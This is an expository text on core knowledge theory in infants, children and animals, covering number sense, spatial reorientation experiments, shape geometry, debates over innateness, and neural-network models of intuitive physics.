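The approximate number system may still help children after they learn to count. Gilmore, McCarthy and Spelke (2007) gave addition and subtraction problems to children who could count but had not yet had arithmetic lessons. The problems used symbols for large numbers but required only an approximate answer, such as whether 20 plus 30 is more than 35. Children from a wide range of social backgrounds succeeded, both in the laboratory and at school. They had no procedure for calculating the answers, so they probably connected the symbols to approximate amounts.

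People who estimate number more precisely also tend to be better at mathematics. Precise estimation may not be the cause, because mathematics lessons also make estimates more precise. Training studies can test whether it is by giving some children extra practice at estimating and comparing them with others. In several experiments, children who had just practised comparing or adding sets of dots did better on problems with number symbols. But in a larger preschool study that Moira Dillon, Spelke and colleagues reported in 2017, games that exercised only the approximate number system did not improve children's later learning of mathematics at school.

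According to Spelke, games that connected pictures of sets and shapes to number words, geometric words and symbols had stronger and longer-lasting effects than games with words and symbols alone. If so, practice with sets helps children learn mathematics, but only when the same games also teach them which words and symbols go with the sets.

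## What sense of geometry do infants and children have?

Core knowledge theorists think that people use different systems of geometry to navigate and to recognise shapes. Finding the way home depends on the distance and direction of things, while recognising a leaf or a triangle depends on the angles between its parts and their relative lengths. These two kinds of information can vary separately. Doubling the size of a drawing changes every distance in it but none of the angles, and a mirror swaps left and right but doesn't change the angles or lengths. Dillon explains in *Divisive language* that, in Spelke's scheme, the place system gives priority to distance and direction, and the form system to the shapes of closed figures and objects.

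Young infants do not yet move around by themselves, so the main evidence on navigation comes from animals and from children aged 18 months and older. Most of this evidence concerns reorientation, which is working out which way one is facing after becoming disoriented.

### Rats that dig in the wrong place

Ken Cheng developed the standard reorientation task in work with rats published in 1986. Cheng and Newcombe describe the procedure in *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals*. A rat found a box of sweet cereal at a random spot in a rectangular arena, 120 by 60 centimetres, and ate some of it. Cheng took the rat out of the room, buried the remaining cereal under sawdust in an identical arena that he had turned at random, and put the rat in 90 seconds later. The rat could have used several cues to orient itself, because the walls differed in brightness, the corner panels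 had different textures, and two of the corners smelled.

The rats often dug in the right place, but they also often dug at the diagonally opposite point. An animal that remembered only the shape of the arena would make this mistake, because a rectangle looks the same after a half turn. If positions are measured in centimetres from the centre, a half turn moves every point (x, y) to (−x, −y). Food buried at (40, 20) is 20 centimetres from a short wall and 10 from a long one, and so is the point (−40, −20). At both points, a rat facing the nearer short wall has the nearer long wall on its left. At the mirror-image point (40, −20), the distances are the same, but the long wall is on the right. A rat that remembered distances but confused left with right would have searched in four places instead of two.

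Cheng's rats dug slightly more at the correct point, though the difference was not statistically significant for any rat. They may have kept some sense of direction while outside the arena. In 1988, Margules and Gallistel repeated the experiment after making sure the rats were disoriented, and the rats chose the two points about equally often. Rats readily use colours and smells in other tasks, so Cheng proposed that they reorient with a "geometric module", a mechanism that uses only the shape of the surroundings.

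### Toddlers and the blue wall

Spelke and Linda Hermer adapted the task for toddlers to learn why people find their way more flexibly than rats. They published their first results in 1994 and a longer series two years later. In Hermer and Spelke (1996), *Modularity and development*, children aged 18 to 24 months entered a white rectangular chamber of about 1.2 by 1.9 metres with a parent. The parent hid a toy behind a panel in one corner, covered the child's eyes and turned the child around at least four times before the child looked for the toy. In a second condition, bright blue fabric covered one short wall, which made all four corners distinguishable.

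The toddlers went mostly to the correct corner or the one diagonally opposite, and the blue wall did not help them choose between the two. Hermer and Spelke wondered whether the children had failed to notice the wall or found it dull. In another experiment, the landmarks were either the blue wall or a large toy truck and a toy bear. An experimenter pointed out the landmarks to a new group and, before one of the sessions, played with them for a few minutes. The table shows where the 16 children in each group searched on their first trial.

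| Room | Correct corner | Opposite corner | Other two corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All white | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| One blue wall | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| One blue wall, pointed out to the child | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Toy truck and toy bear, pointed out to the child | 6 | 7 | 3 |

In the third row, drawing attention to the blue wall seems to have helped, but the advantage did not last. Over three trials, those children chose the correct corner 23 times and the opposite corner 19 times. The children in the second row did not learn from their mistakes. By the third trial, ten of them went to the opposite corner and only two to the correct one. Adults in the same chamber used the blue wall almost without error.

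The children might have forgotten the colours while they were being turned, so Hermer and Spelke tested this. They put two boxes with different colours and patterns in opposite corners and hid the toy inside one of them. Disoriented children chose the right box 58% of the time, which could easily be chance. Children who stayed oriented but had their eyes covered while the experimenter moved the boxes chose the right one 87% of the time. A third group was disoriented and then left the chamber to search the same boxes outside, and 11 of 16 were right on the first trial and 13 of 16 on the second. The experimenter who scored the third group knew where the toy was, which weakens that result. Still, disoriented children apparently used their memory of the box's appearance to find it after it had moved, but not to work out which way they were facing.

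### Distance or appearance?

The children might have compared what they saw with a mental snapshot, without any idea of distance. Some insects navigate in roughly this way. Honeybees trained to find food among small, nearby landmarks will search among larger, more distant ones that look the same from where the food should be. In a rectangular room, a long wall looks very different from a short one, and this could outweigh a difference in colour. Huttenlocher and Lourenco proposed more broadly that children can reorient by any property that varies by degree, such as brightness or the size of a pattern. Toddlers in their study reoriented in a square room with large dots on two opposite walls and small dots on the others.

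The dots may have worked by creating an illusion of depth, since a surface with large, widely spaced dots looks nearer than one with small, dense dots. The square room might have looked slightly rectangular to a toddler. *Spontaneous Reorientation Is Guided by Perceived Surface Distance* (Lee, Winkler-Rhoades and Spelke, 2012) tested this by putting the dots in a room that really was slightly rectangular. If children respond to the dots themselves, it should not matter which walls have the large ones. If the dots work through apparent distance, large dots on the nearer walls should exaggerate the room's shape, and large dots on the farther walls should cancel it.

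| Room | Age | Searches in the two corners that fit (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, side lengths 8 to 9 | 3 years | 66% |
| Plain, side lengths 24 to 25 | 3 years | 53% |
| Square, large dots on two walls | 18–24 months | 61% |
| Square, black and white walls | 18–24 months | 55% |
| Square, dark and light grey walls | 18–24 months | 47% |
| Side lengths 9 to 10, large dots on the nearer walls | 18–24 months | 61% |
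| Side lengths 9 to 10, large dots on the farther walls | 18–24 months | 47% |

The last two rows favour the distance account, and the top row shows that three-year-olds can reorient using a difference in wall distance of only about an eighth. However, each row comes from 16 children, and 61% is not far above chance. Lee and colleagues had earlier failed to reproduce the dot effect with three-year-olds. They also tested 80 children in rooms with bright and dark walls and never found the brightness effect that other laboratories had reported. They suggest that brightness affects apparent distance only under certain lighting, but they proposed this after seeing the results.

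Lee and colleagues cite studies in which children reoriented by a rectangular frame only two centimetres high, or by a low hump on the floor, but not by much more visible shapes drawn on a flat surface. If children reoriented by matching images, the drawn shapes should have worked better, because they change the image more. These results concern what children do without training, and children may well learn to match images too.

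### Why do landmarks help in bigger rooms?

The strongest evidence against a geometric module comes from changing the size of the room. Amy Learmonth, Lynn Nadel and Nora Newcombe compared a chamber like Hermer and Spelke's with a larger one of the same shape. Young children ignored the coloured wall in the small chamber, but in the large one they used it to choose between the two opposite corners. A module that cannot process colour should ignore the wall whatever the size of the room.

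*Why size counts* (Jones, Learmonth and colleagues, 2008) reports five experiments on why room size matters. They found that it matters both because small rooms restrict children's movement and because the landmark is closer. Children also succeed at a younger age when the toy is next to the landmark. It makes sense that distance matters, because a child's step changes the direction of a nearby wall much more than that of a distant one, so the distant wall is a better guide to which way the child is facing.

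On this view, children combine all the cues they have and give more weight to the more reliable ones. A simple version shows how this could explain both sets of results. Let *g* be the probability that the child's memory of the room's shape picks out the right pair of corners, and *q* the probability that the coloured wall picks out the right half of the room. If the two cues are independent, then:

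P(correct corner) = g × q

P(opposite corner) = g × (1 − q)

Suppose a child goes to one of the two geometrically correct corners with probability *g* = 0.9, and picks the right one of the two with probability *q*. If the wall is useless to the child, *q* is 0.5 and the child goes to each corner 45% of the time. If the child trusts the wall and *q* is 0.9, the child goes to the right corner 81% of the time and the other 9%. The geometric-module theory keeps *q* at 0.5 in every room, while the weighting theory lets it rise with the reliability of the landmark. Xu, Regier and Newcombe built a model that combines geometry, direction and language (*An adaptive cue combination model of spatial reorientation*), and reported that it accounts for data from several earlier studies. However, a model with adjustable weights can fit many patterns, so it is more convincing when researchers set the weights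 from a separate measure of how reliable each cue is.

Cheng and Newcombe describe a similar shift in rats. Rats often made the half-turn error when looking for food in a dry rectangular arena, but not when trying to escape the same arena filled with water. Rats can also learn to use landmarks over many trials. The error is therefore not inevitable, although the geometric-module theory could still be right about what animals do before practice.

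Spelke and her colleagues reply that two processes guide the search. One restores the sense of direction using only the shape of the surroundings, and the other links a place directly to a nearby object, as in "the toy is at the red box". This account, described by Kinzler and Spelke, predicts that in a round room with one red box and two identical blue ones, a disoriented child will find a toy hidden at the red box but will not be able to use the red box to tell the blue boxes apart. Four-year-olds behaved this way. The account also explains why children do better when the toy is next to the landmark. It fits less well with Hermer and Spelke's own result for the two patterned boxes, where a direct link to the box should have been enough, and it does not explain why children in a large room use a coloured wall to find a toy hidden at the other end.

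Researchers also disagree about whether children use objects in a room to reorient. In *Children's use of geometry and landmarks to reorient in an open space* (2001), Gouteux and Spelke hid a toy in one of several containers in an open circular space, and three- and four-year-olds did not reorient by the containers' arrangement. Critics replied that children may ignore small objects because, unlike walls, they can be moved. Lee and Spelke therefore varied the size, movement and position of objects in a round room across the seven experiments of *A modular geometric mechanism for reorientation in children* (2010), and concluded that a geometric module explained the results best. By contrast, Nardini, Atkinson and Burgess concluded in *Children reorient using the left/right sense of coloured landmarks at 18–24 months* (2008) that children can use colour to reorient, and argued that earlier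 studies had not fully tested this ability.

Evidence from many species, including newly hatched chicks, supports a preference for reorienting by the shape of the surroundings. It does not show that young children can never reorient by anything else. Under the weighting theory, the preference could come from experience, since walls rarely move, so the dispute is now mainly about whether the preference is built in or learned.

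### A blind child's short cut

Animals seldom lose their bearings completely. They usually keep track of how far and in which direction they have gone, an ability known as path integration. Barbara Landau studied it in a young blind child who seemed to know the layout of her home. In Spelke's account, Landau led the child from her mother to each of three objects in a room and back, then took her to one of the objects and asked her to walk to another. The child had never walked between them, but she turned in roughly the right direction and went roughly the right distance.

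To do this, she had to combine two routes she knew. Suppose that, from the mother, one object was three metres straight ahead and the other was four metres to the right. The direct path between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres long and leaves the first object at 53 degrees to the line back to the mother. The child cannot have done this calculation consciously, but she behaved as if she had represented both distances and the angle between them. She had never seen a room, so vision cannot explain the ability. But one child's approximate routes are limited evidence, and she had been walking and exploring by touch long enough to have learned a great deal.

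Spelke attributes path integration to the same core system as reorientation. Duval's *Is there only one innate modular system for spatial navigation?* argues that it needs its own system. The argument depends on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Researchers trained mice to run along a virtual track and lick for a reward near the end. When they artificially activated cells for the start of the track while a mouse was halfway along, it more often ran past the reward, as if its estimate of its position had been set back. In another experiment, adding smells along the track increased the number of place cells and helped mice find the reward in the dark. Place cells therefore seem to carry out path integration and respond to smells, whereas the geometric module is supposed to ignore smells. These findings are good evidence against a single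 sealed-off system for all navigation, but the module could still be one of several systems that send signals to the place cells.

Duval also proposes a system for recognising which environment one is in. A navigator with memories of many places has to choose one before comparing its shape with the surroundings, a problem Duval (2019) set out in *The representation selection problem*. Mice seem to solve it with landmarks. In a 2015 study, they used a landmark to tell which of two rooms they were in, but ignored it when working out which way they were facing, within the same trial. Spelke had objected that animals are almost never moved suddenly to a different place in nature, so they would not have evolved a mechanism for it. Duval replies that an animal exploring in a loop, or walking through fog, needs to recognise where it is because its running estimate of its position becomes less accurate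 as it moves.

In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024), Spelke treats Duval's proposal as an argument for a system devoted to landmarks. She admits that navigation by landmarks "deserved more respect than my book gave it", but leaves open whether it comes from another core system or from general abilities to perceive and remember.

### The geometry of shapes

The evidence from infants is weakest for shapes. In a 2020 study by Dillon, Véronique Izard and Spelke, seven-month-olds noticed changes in the relative lengths of a figure's lines, but not changes in its angles, when the figure appeared at many different sizes and orientations. Vladislav Ayzenberg and Stella Lourenco found that infants, like adults, judge objects as similar if they share a "skeleton", the branching line that runs through the middle of a shape. These results show what infants notice, but they fall well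 short of showing that infants have a core system for shape that guides later learning. Most of the evidence for such a system comes from older children, adults with little schooling, and other animals.

In 2006 Stanislas Dehaene, Izard, Pierre Pica and Spelke tested the Mundurucu, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, many of whom had little or no schooling. They showed each person sets of six pictures, five of which illustrated a geometric idea such as parallel lines or a right angle, and asked the person to point to the one that did not. The Mundurucu were right about two thirds of the time, compared with one in six expected from guessing. Mundurucu children did as well as Mundurucu adults, and American children had similar scores. Educated American adults did better. The Mundurucu had trouble with pictures of transformations such as reflections. In a second task, most Mundurucu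 could use a simple diagram to find an object hidden under one of three containers.

In 2011, Izard and the same colleagues followed this up by asking about points and lines that nobody can see, such as lines that go on forever. The Mundurucu agreed that on a perfectly flat surface there is exactly one line through a given point that never meets another given line. When they saw two corners of a triangle and estimated the third, the three angles added up to about 180 degrees. American children too young to have studied geometry only partly showed these intuitions. People therefore probably don't need geometry lessons to develop such ideas. The results do not show that the ideas are inborn, because the Mundurucu children had spent years walking along paths and handling objects, and the younger American children's partial success suggests that the intuitions develop during childhood.

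If children start with separate systems for places and shapes, they should be able to use one without the other. Dillon, Huang and Spelke tested this with four-year-olds in 2013. One task measured how well the children reoriented, and another measured how well they compared shapes. The children also used simple maps to find locations in a triangular space. Some locations depended on the distances of the walls and others on the angles of the corners. Children who were good at reorienting did better with the distance locations, and children who were good at comparing shapes did better with the angle locations. The children showed no sign of combining distance and angle, although the maps and instructions were the same throughout. This is the best direct evidence for two kinds of geometry in young children, though it is correlational, and an experiment that changed one ability and measured the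 effect on the other would be stronger. Spelke suggests that language later helps children combine the two into the single geometry taught at school.

A core system for shape should also exist in other animals, but the evidence is divided. Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues (2021) showed people and baboons sets of six four-sided figures. Five had the same shape at different sizes and rotations, and the sixth had one corner out of place. People found the odd figure much more easily when the other five were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular. This was true of French adults, French preschoolers, and Himba adults in Namibia with little schooling. Baboons learned to pick out odd pictures, but the regularity of the shapes did not affect their performance. A standard neural network for recognising images predicted the baboons' choices well, while predicting people's choices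 required a model that included properties such as right angles and parallel sides. The researchers concluded that a sense of geometric regularity may be uniquely human.

A 2025 study of carrion crows weakened the conclusion that only humans have a sense of geometric regularity. Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder trained two crows to peck at the odd shape among six, and then tested them on four-sided figures. The crows did better with regular figures, without any training on regularity. Two birds are a small sample, but even one crow with this ability would show that it is not unique to humans. The ancestors of humans and crows separated more than 300 million years ago, while those of humans and baboons separated within about the last 30 million. If humans and crows inherited the ability from a common ancestor, the ancestors of baboons probably had it too, so either baboons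 lost it or the task failed to reveal it. Otherwise, crows and humans evolved it independently, and it is not the kind of ancient shared system that core knowledge theory describes.

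## Is this knowledge inborn or learned very early?

Most of the infants in the experiments on objects, agents and number were at least three months old. By that age they had spent hundreds of hours watching things move, so early learning could explain their success just as well as inborn knowledge. The best evidence for distinguishing these explanations comes from babies and animals with almost no experience, but whether it shows that the knowledge is innate depends on the definition of "innate".

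### What counts as innate

Spelke revised her definition of innateness after criticism of her book. Under the new definition, a cognitive system is innate if it is present and working when the infant has a first effective informational encounter with the things the system applies to. A system is learned if such encounters shape it.

The word "effective" matters because a young animal's senses may not be ready. Eleanor Gibson used a "visual cliff" to test rats and cats that had grown up in the dark. The cliff is a platform with a small step down on one side and what looks like a deep drop on the other, with a sheet of glass that makes both sides equally safe. The rats avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. The cats walked on both sides at first, but avoided the deep side after a few days in the light. They could not have learned this caution from walking on the glass, which had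 held them up every time. So by Spelke's definition, depth perception is innate in cats even though it failed on the first day.

By this definition, whether a system is inborn depends only on whether it needs experience of its own subject matter to develop. An inborn system may still need other kinds of experience, and the definition doesn't mention genes.

Moore and Lewkowicz object that calling the object system a product of evolution does not explain how a baby comes to have it, which they think most needs explaining. They argue that every trait develops from genes interacting with conditions inside and outside the body, from conception onwards. Natural selection changes how common a trait is in a population, but each individual has to develop the trait afresh. They also see nothing special about abilities present at birth, since walking appears a year later and is just as important. They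 worry that the label "core" discourages research into how these abilities develop. Such research could help explain why social communication develops differently in autism.

Spelke replies that Moore and Lewkowicz define learning too broadly, as any functional change that results from experience. By that definition, a concussion from a fall would count as learning if it changed how someone thinks. Moore and Lewkowicz also want researchers to treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until experiments rule it out. She calls this standard impossible to meet, because no experiment on a living animal can remove the stimulation from its own heartbeat. In her view, a good experiment tests a hypothesis against its reasonable rivals.

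Core knowledge theorists and empiricists disagree about whether infants need to see objects before they can represent them. Moore and Lewkowicz are largely asking something different: how the brain builds that ability. Researchers can answer the first question without answering the second, but Moore and Lewkowicz are right that calling the ability "innate" leaves the process unexplained.

### Newborns and the jumping rod

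The first tests of newborns counted against the theory. Four-month-olds see a rod that moves behind a block as a single object. When Alan Slater and colleagues showed newborns the same kind of display in 1990, the babies afterwards looked longer at a complete rod than at a broken one, which suggests they had seen two separate pieces. Slater's team got the same result in 1994 with a larger gap in depth between the rod and the block.

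Later studies suggested that the youngest babies could not see the displays well enough. According to Bulf's *Object Perception in Early Infancy*, two-month-olds showed no preference after the standard display, but they perceived one rod when Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin made more of it visible by shortening the block or cutting gaps in it. One-month-olds perceived a striped pattern as continuing behind a block if the block was narrow and the stripes were broad enough for their blurry vision.

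Newborns also cannot follow a moving object smoothly, so their eyes jump after it and lag behind. Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006), in *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, therefore used stroboscopic motion, in which an object appears in one position and then in another, with nothing in between. A baby can follow this using only eye jumps. The newborns, who were three days old on average, perceived a partly hidden rod as one connected object under these conditions, but not when it slid continuously.

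Valenza and Bulf (2011), in *Early development of object unity*, then tested whether newborns need to see something in front of the rod. They replaced the block with four separate fragments arranged to look like a rectangle. Newborns perceived a single rod behind this illusory rectangle, as they did behind a real one, but not when the experimenters rotated the fragments so that no rectangle appeared. Babies who joined any parts that moved together should have succeeded with the rotated fragments too. The newborns also had no built-in preference for either of the test rods.

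These results are the closest that research on humans has come to testing the object system at its starting point. However, both studies come from the same research group and test only whether infants see the visible parts of an object as belonging together, and three-day-olds have already had some hours of looking. Immature senses can be blamed for any failure, but here that explanation led to the correct prediction that a different kind of motion would work.

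There is less evidence about other abilities. Newborns matched the number of syllables they heard to the number of shapes they saw, and they seem to perceive the real size of things. *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* describes how Slater and colleagues showed newborns a cube at several distances, then showed it beside a cube of a different size, placed so that both cast images of the same size on the eye. The babies looked longer at the new cube, so they must have taken distance into account. Moore and Lewkowicz point out that researchers cannot yet test newborns fairly in most of the proposed core domains, and Spelke often has to rely on older infants.

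### Chicks with no visual past

Even a newborn has had hours of visual experience, which controlled rearing can prevent. Chicks are good subjects because they can see and walk soon after hatching. They also imprint on the first conspicuous object they see, becoming attached to it and trying to stay near it, so they have a reason to search for it. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, the experimenters incubated the eggs in darkness and moved the hatchlings, still in darkness, to separate chambers. Apart from virtual objects on two screens, the chambers contained no solid objects with clear boundaries.

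The clearest result concerns living things. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato, 2005) reports that chicks hatched in the dark preferred to approach moving points of light placed as if on the body and limbs of a walking animal. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* describes the comparison displays, in which the dots either moved at random or kept the outline of a hen while it moved rigidly up and down. The chicks were therefore responding to the way an animal's parts move. They liked a cat's walk as much as a hen's, which fits Spelke's view that inborn knowledge is very general.

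Chicks may also have inborn expectations about social encounters. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion* (2024), Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues tested chicks with no visual experience on two hens made of moving dots, either facing each other or back to back. Females preferred the hens that faced each other and males had no preference, a difference the researchers had expected because males of this species are less socially motivated. Human infants don't expect two people in conversation to keep facing each other until about ten months, so the chicks' preference may require much less understanding than that expectation does.

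Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024) tested the sense of number in newly hatched chicks in *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*. The chicks saw flashing dots whose size, crowding, total perimeter and spread varied at random. They distinguished sets whose numbers differed by a ratio of three to one, the same ratio that human newborns seem to need. A gene that brain cells switch on when they are active also showed different patterns depending on whether the number changed or stayed the same.

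Older chicks can keep track of sets they cannot see. Rugani, Rosa Salva and Regolin (2014), in *Lateralized mechanisms for encoding of object*, describe a task in which chicks grew up with a set of identical objects as companions. On the fourth day, an experimenter hid the objects one by one, five behind one screen and ten behind another, or six and nine, and chicks can tell such sets apart.

Chicks and infants both fail to distinguish three identical objects from four. But Rugani, Loconsole and colleagues (2022), in *Processing Individually Distinctive Schematic-Faces Supports Proto-Arithmetical Counting in the Young Domestic Chicken*, found that chicks could tell three from four when each object had a different bird-like face. Chicks that grew up with seven copies of one face still failed. The limit therefore depends partly on how easy the objects are to tell apart. *Distinct early-life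 mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks* (2026) notes that total area, outline and spread may influence judgments of number, so the old question of whether subjects respond to number or amount applies to birds too.

Chicks' use of room geometry is a strong case for inborn knowledge. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2008) reared chicks in rectangular or circular cages and then trained them to find a place in a rectangular enclosure. The chicks from circular cages had never lived between long and short walls, but they used the enclosure's shape as well as the chicks from rectangular cages did. In *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays*, Davidson, Miller and colleagues (2017) count this ability among the best evidence for core knowledge in animals. The experiment shows that chicks can use corners without growing up with them, although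 they did learn the task in a rectangular space.

*Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the domestic chicken, reports that two-day-old chicks pass some tests of finding fully hidden objects and fail others. They have trouble using the direction a ball was moving when it disappeared to work out where it went. But if they have imprinted on the ball and only one of two screens could be hiding it, they can choose the right screen.

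### How much experience does controlled rearing remove?

Most of these chicks had some experience of objects. In *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, each chick lived from a few hours after hatching in a cage with a hanging red cylinder, food, water and a hole to look through. Such a chick could learn a lot about solid things in a few days. Moore and Lewkowicz cite the psychologist Daniel Lehrman's 1953 warning that an isolation experiment can only show that the missing experience was probably not directly involved. It cannot rule out a role for the experiences the animal still had.

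A study of young jays illustrates how hard it is to tell inborn knowledge from early learning. Davidson and colleagues gave some birds fruit hanging on strings and others fruit fixed to a board with a hidden nail. At three months, neither group looked longer at pictures of cheese without proper support. At six months, the birds that had never seen fruit on a string looked longer at unsupported cheese with a string hanging below it, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. The researchers suggest that the expectation may develop without experience of strings, but the birds could also have learned from falling feathers or leaves. The birds that knew strings looked longer at cheese with a string above it that could have held it, perhaps because they had received worms with hanging fruit and were expecting a reward.

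Experience can also be necessary. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks grew up with one virtual object, which either had surfaces or was only a line drawing. They learned to recognise the objects with surfaces but not the line drawings, whether the object turned through a small angle or all the way round. Recognising an object by its form therefore depends on what a chick sees after hatching. Chicks could still inherit some expectations about how objects move, but this finding is a reason not to assume that all their abilities are inborn because one is.

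### From chicks to people

Experiments with chicks can show that a brain is able to develop an ability without a particular kind of experience, which refutes any argument that the ability could only come from that experience. They don't show that human babies develop the ability in the same way. Moore and Lewkowicz compare a bird's wing with a human arm, which come from the same ancestral limb but have different bones. Human infants also spend months unable to move around, and they could use that time to learn what a chick needs as soon as it hatches.

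Vallortigara (2024), in *Core knowledge as a neuro-ethologist views it*, argues that if evolution can provide a mechanism, it would be odd for humans to go through the slow and risky process of learning the same thing by trial and error. For example, he and Lucia Regolin showed in 1995 that newly hatched chicks perceive partly hidden objects as whole, at a time when human babies seemed to need four months to do so. Human newborns later succeeded too when the object moved in jumps, which suggested that they had the mechanism all along but could not yet process smooth motion. Without that human evidence, the argument is weaker, because slow and risky learning may matter less to an infant whose parents feed and protect it.

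Animal studies can also help researchers find flaws in tests of humans. Many people associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right. Some researchers attributed this to reading from left to right, because young children and people without writing had not shown it. But newborn chicks showed a similar association, so Vallortigara and his colleagues tested Italian adults, Italian preschoolers and Himba adults, whose culture has no writing system. Only the Italian adults showed the association in an explicit task, but all three groups showed it in an implicit one. The researchers concluded that there is both a biological tendency and a cultural one.

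The findings in chicks also challenge the claim that core systems last throughout life. Vallortigara reports that chicks' preference for things that change speed lasts only a short period after hatching, and that a thyroid hormone can bring it back. An early bias that disappears once the animal has learned what it needs guides learning but is not the permanent system that Spelke describes. Finding out whether the same happens in people requires evidence from adults.

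### Activity and learning before birth

If a system works at the first encounter, something must have prepared it. The best candidate is activity that the brain generates by itself, such as the waves of activity in fetal mice that resemble what an animal sees as it moves. These waves start in the retina and pass to the superior colliculus, a structure below the cortex.

Spelke suggests that similar activity might simulate solid objects moving and colliding, preparing an infant's brain for real ones. She also sees a link with the jumping rod, because the superior colliculus typically responds to jumping motion but not to smooth motion. She presents the idea as a guess, and there is no direct evidence that a fetal brain simulates collisions.

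Spontaneous neural activity before birth blurs the line between inborn and learned. It changes the brain, so it is a kind of experience. But a fetal mouse with waves of activity in its retina has not encountered a landscape, so Spelke's definition would still count the result as innate. Moore and Lewkowicz consider this arbitrary, because a cell in the cortex responds to signals whether they start in another part of the brain or outside the body. They also ask what causes the activity.

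Another critic, Vincent Reid, argues in *The key to understanding core knowledge resides in the fetus* (2024) that the search for the origins of core knowledge should start before birth, because babies already learn in the last three months of pregnancy. The melody of a newborn's cry reflects the language it heard in the womb. Fetuses also move their eyes to follow a light on the mother's abdomen, and measurements of their brain activity suggest that they respond to changes in number. Reid proposes that a fetus might learn about agents from its own movements or from the mother's reactions to it. If so, a newborn's preference for things that move themselves could come from experience in the womb. These proposals need much more testing, because fetal experiments are short, usually compare only two conditions, and cannot yet measure how well a fetus is attending.

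Spelke answers that rats and chicks reared in darkness before and after birth perceive the world at least as well as human newborns do, so learning from light in the womb can play only a limited part. This is a good reply about vision, but rearing animals in darkness does not remove their experience of touch and movement. A fetus pushes against the wall of the womb, and a chick pushes against its shell, so both could learn that one solid thing stops another.

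### What a general learner can pick up

Opponents argue that infants need no special system because a general learner would soon work out how objects behave. Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates and colleagues made the classic version of this argument in their 1996 book *Rethinking Innateness*. They used connectionist networks, which consist of many simple units and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between them.

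*Rethinking Innateness* separates three things that could be inborn: knowledge itself, in the form of detailed connections between brain cells; architecture, such as the types of cells and the number of layers; and timing, such as when a region matures. The book argues that detailed inborn knowledge is rare in the cortex. When surgeons redirected signals from a ferret's eyes to the part of its brain that usually handles sound, for example, the cells there began to respond to visual features. Timing can explain some abilities that seem to require inborn knowledge. One neural network learned the structure of sentences only if its memory was short at first and then grew, because the short memory made it learn simple patterns before complex ones.

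This argument conflicts with core knowledge theory less than it seems. The book's claim is about the cortex, whereas Spelke now links newborns' perception of moving objects to a structure below the cortex. A system that came from inborn architecture and timing could also count as innate under her definition if it worked at the first encounter.

Fränken, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, tested a model that learns from very little data. It received ten images from each of eight miniature worlds based on infant experiments. In one, a block moved from side to side, and in others a block melted or passed behind something. An image encoder turned each image into a grid of codes. The model then searched for short programs that predicted the next grid from the current one by combining basic functions, such as adding, taking the overlap of two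 shapes, or moving a shape by some number of squares. It scored each program with Bayes' rule, favoring simple programs that fitted the images.

After about 1,000 search steps, the model represented a block as continuing to exist behind an obstacle. It also treated two touching blocks as one object when a single rule explained their movement, and as two when one moved and the other stayed still. It learned less well when the hidden block never came back into view.

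A simplified example shows where persistence comes from. Suppose that each function in a program multiplies its prior by one tenth. The rule "keep moving right" uses one function. A rule in which the block vanishes behind the obstacle and a new one appears on the other side might use three. If both predict the visible images equally well, then:

P(one block | images) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 0.99

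The learner has no principle about objects, but its bias towards simple rules makes it strongly favour a single lasting block. Two features of the model weaken the comparison with infants. The move function shifts a whole shape without changing it, so a short program can describe rigid motion from the start, while melting takes a longer one. Fränken and colleagues also trained the image encoder before the search began, so the model had used more data than the ten images.

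Networks trained on video start with fewer hand-made functions but need far more data. In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) trained a network on computer-made videos of simple physical events. About 28 hours of video was enough for the network to show more "surprise", measured as larger prediction errors, when objects vanished or passed through each other. But the network received information about which parts of each picture belonged to which object, and the principle of cohesion gives an infant much of the same information. The network also learned inertia, which young infants seem not to expect.

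In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos in its own internal code instead of pixel by pixel. Its prediction errors were larger for impossible events, such as objects disappearing or changing shape, than for possible ones. A version trained on only one week of video still told the two apart better than chance, whereas networks that predicted pixels performed closer to chance. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a learner can understand basic physics without built-in core knowledge.

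One week of video is 168 hours. An infant who looks around for eight hours a day would see that much in three weeks, so a baby of three and a half months has had plenty of time to learn in this way, but a three-day-old has not. The network's video was also easier to learn from than a newborn's blurred view, because the people filming it pointed the camera at what mattered.

These models rebut one argument for innateness, that experience is too poor to teach such principles, but they do not show that infants learn them. A rat could learn to avoid cliffs by falling, yet rats reared in the dark avoid a cliff the first time they see one. To show that infants learn object persistence from what they see, researchers would need evidence that different experience leads to different expectations. For instance, if chicks learn persistence this way, a chick reared among objects that often vanish should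 expect objects to vanish.

### Are six systems too few?

Margolis and Laurence criticise Spelke for the opposite reason, that she assumes too little inborn structure. In their view, the debate is about the "acquisition base", the unlearned part of the mind that makes all learning possible. Empiricists put little in it beyond the senses, movement and general ways of learning, while rationalists add abstract representations and domain-specific ways of learning.

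The inborn base could include many things besides core systems. Margolis and Laurence suggest rules of grammar, biases of attention, particular motivations, and links between the inborn systems. Some of these might appear only well after birth. That possibility makes their view harder to test, because a trait's absence in newborns would no longer count against it. But it follows from their definition, since a trait can mature late without being learned.

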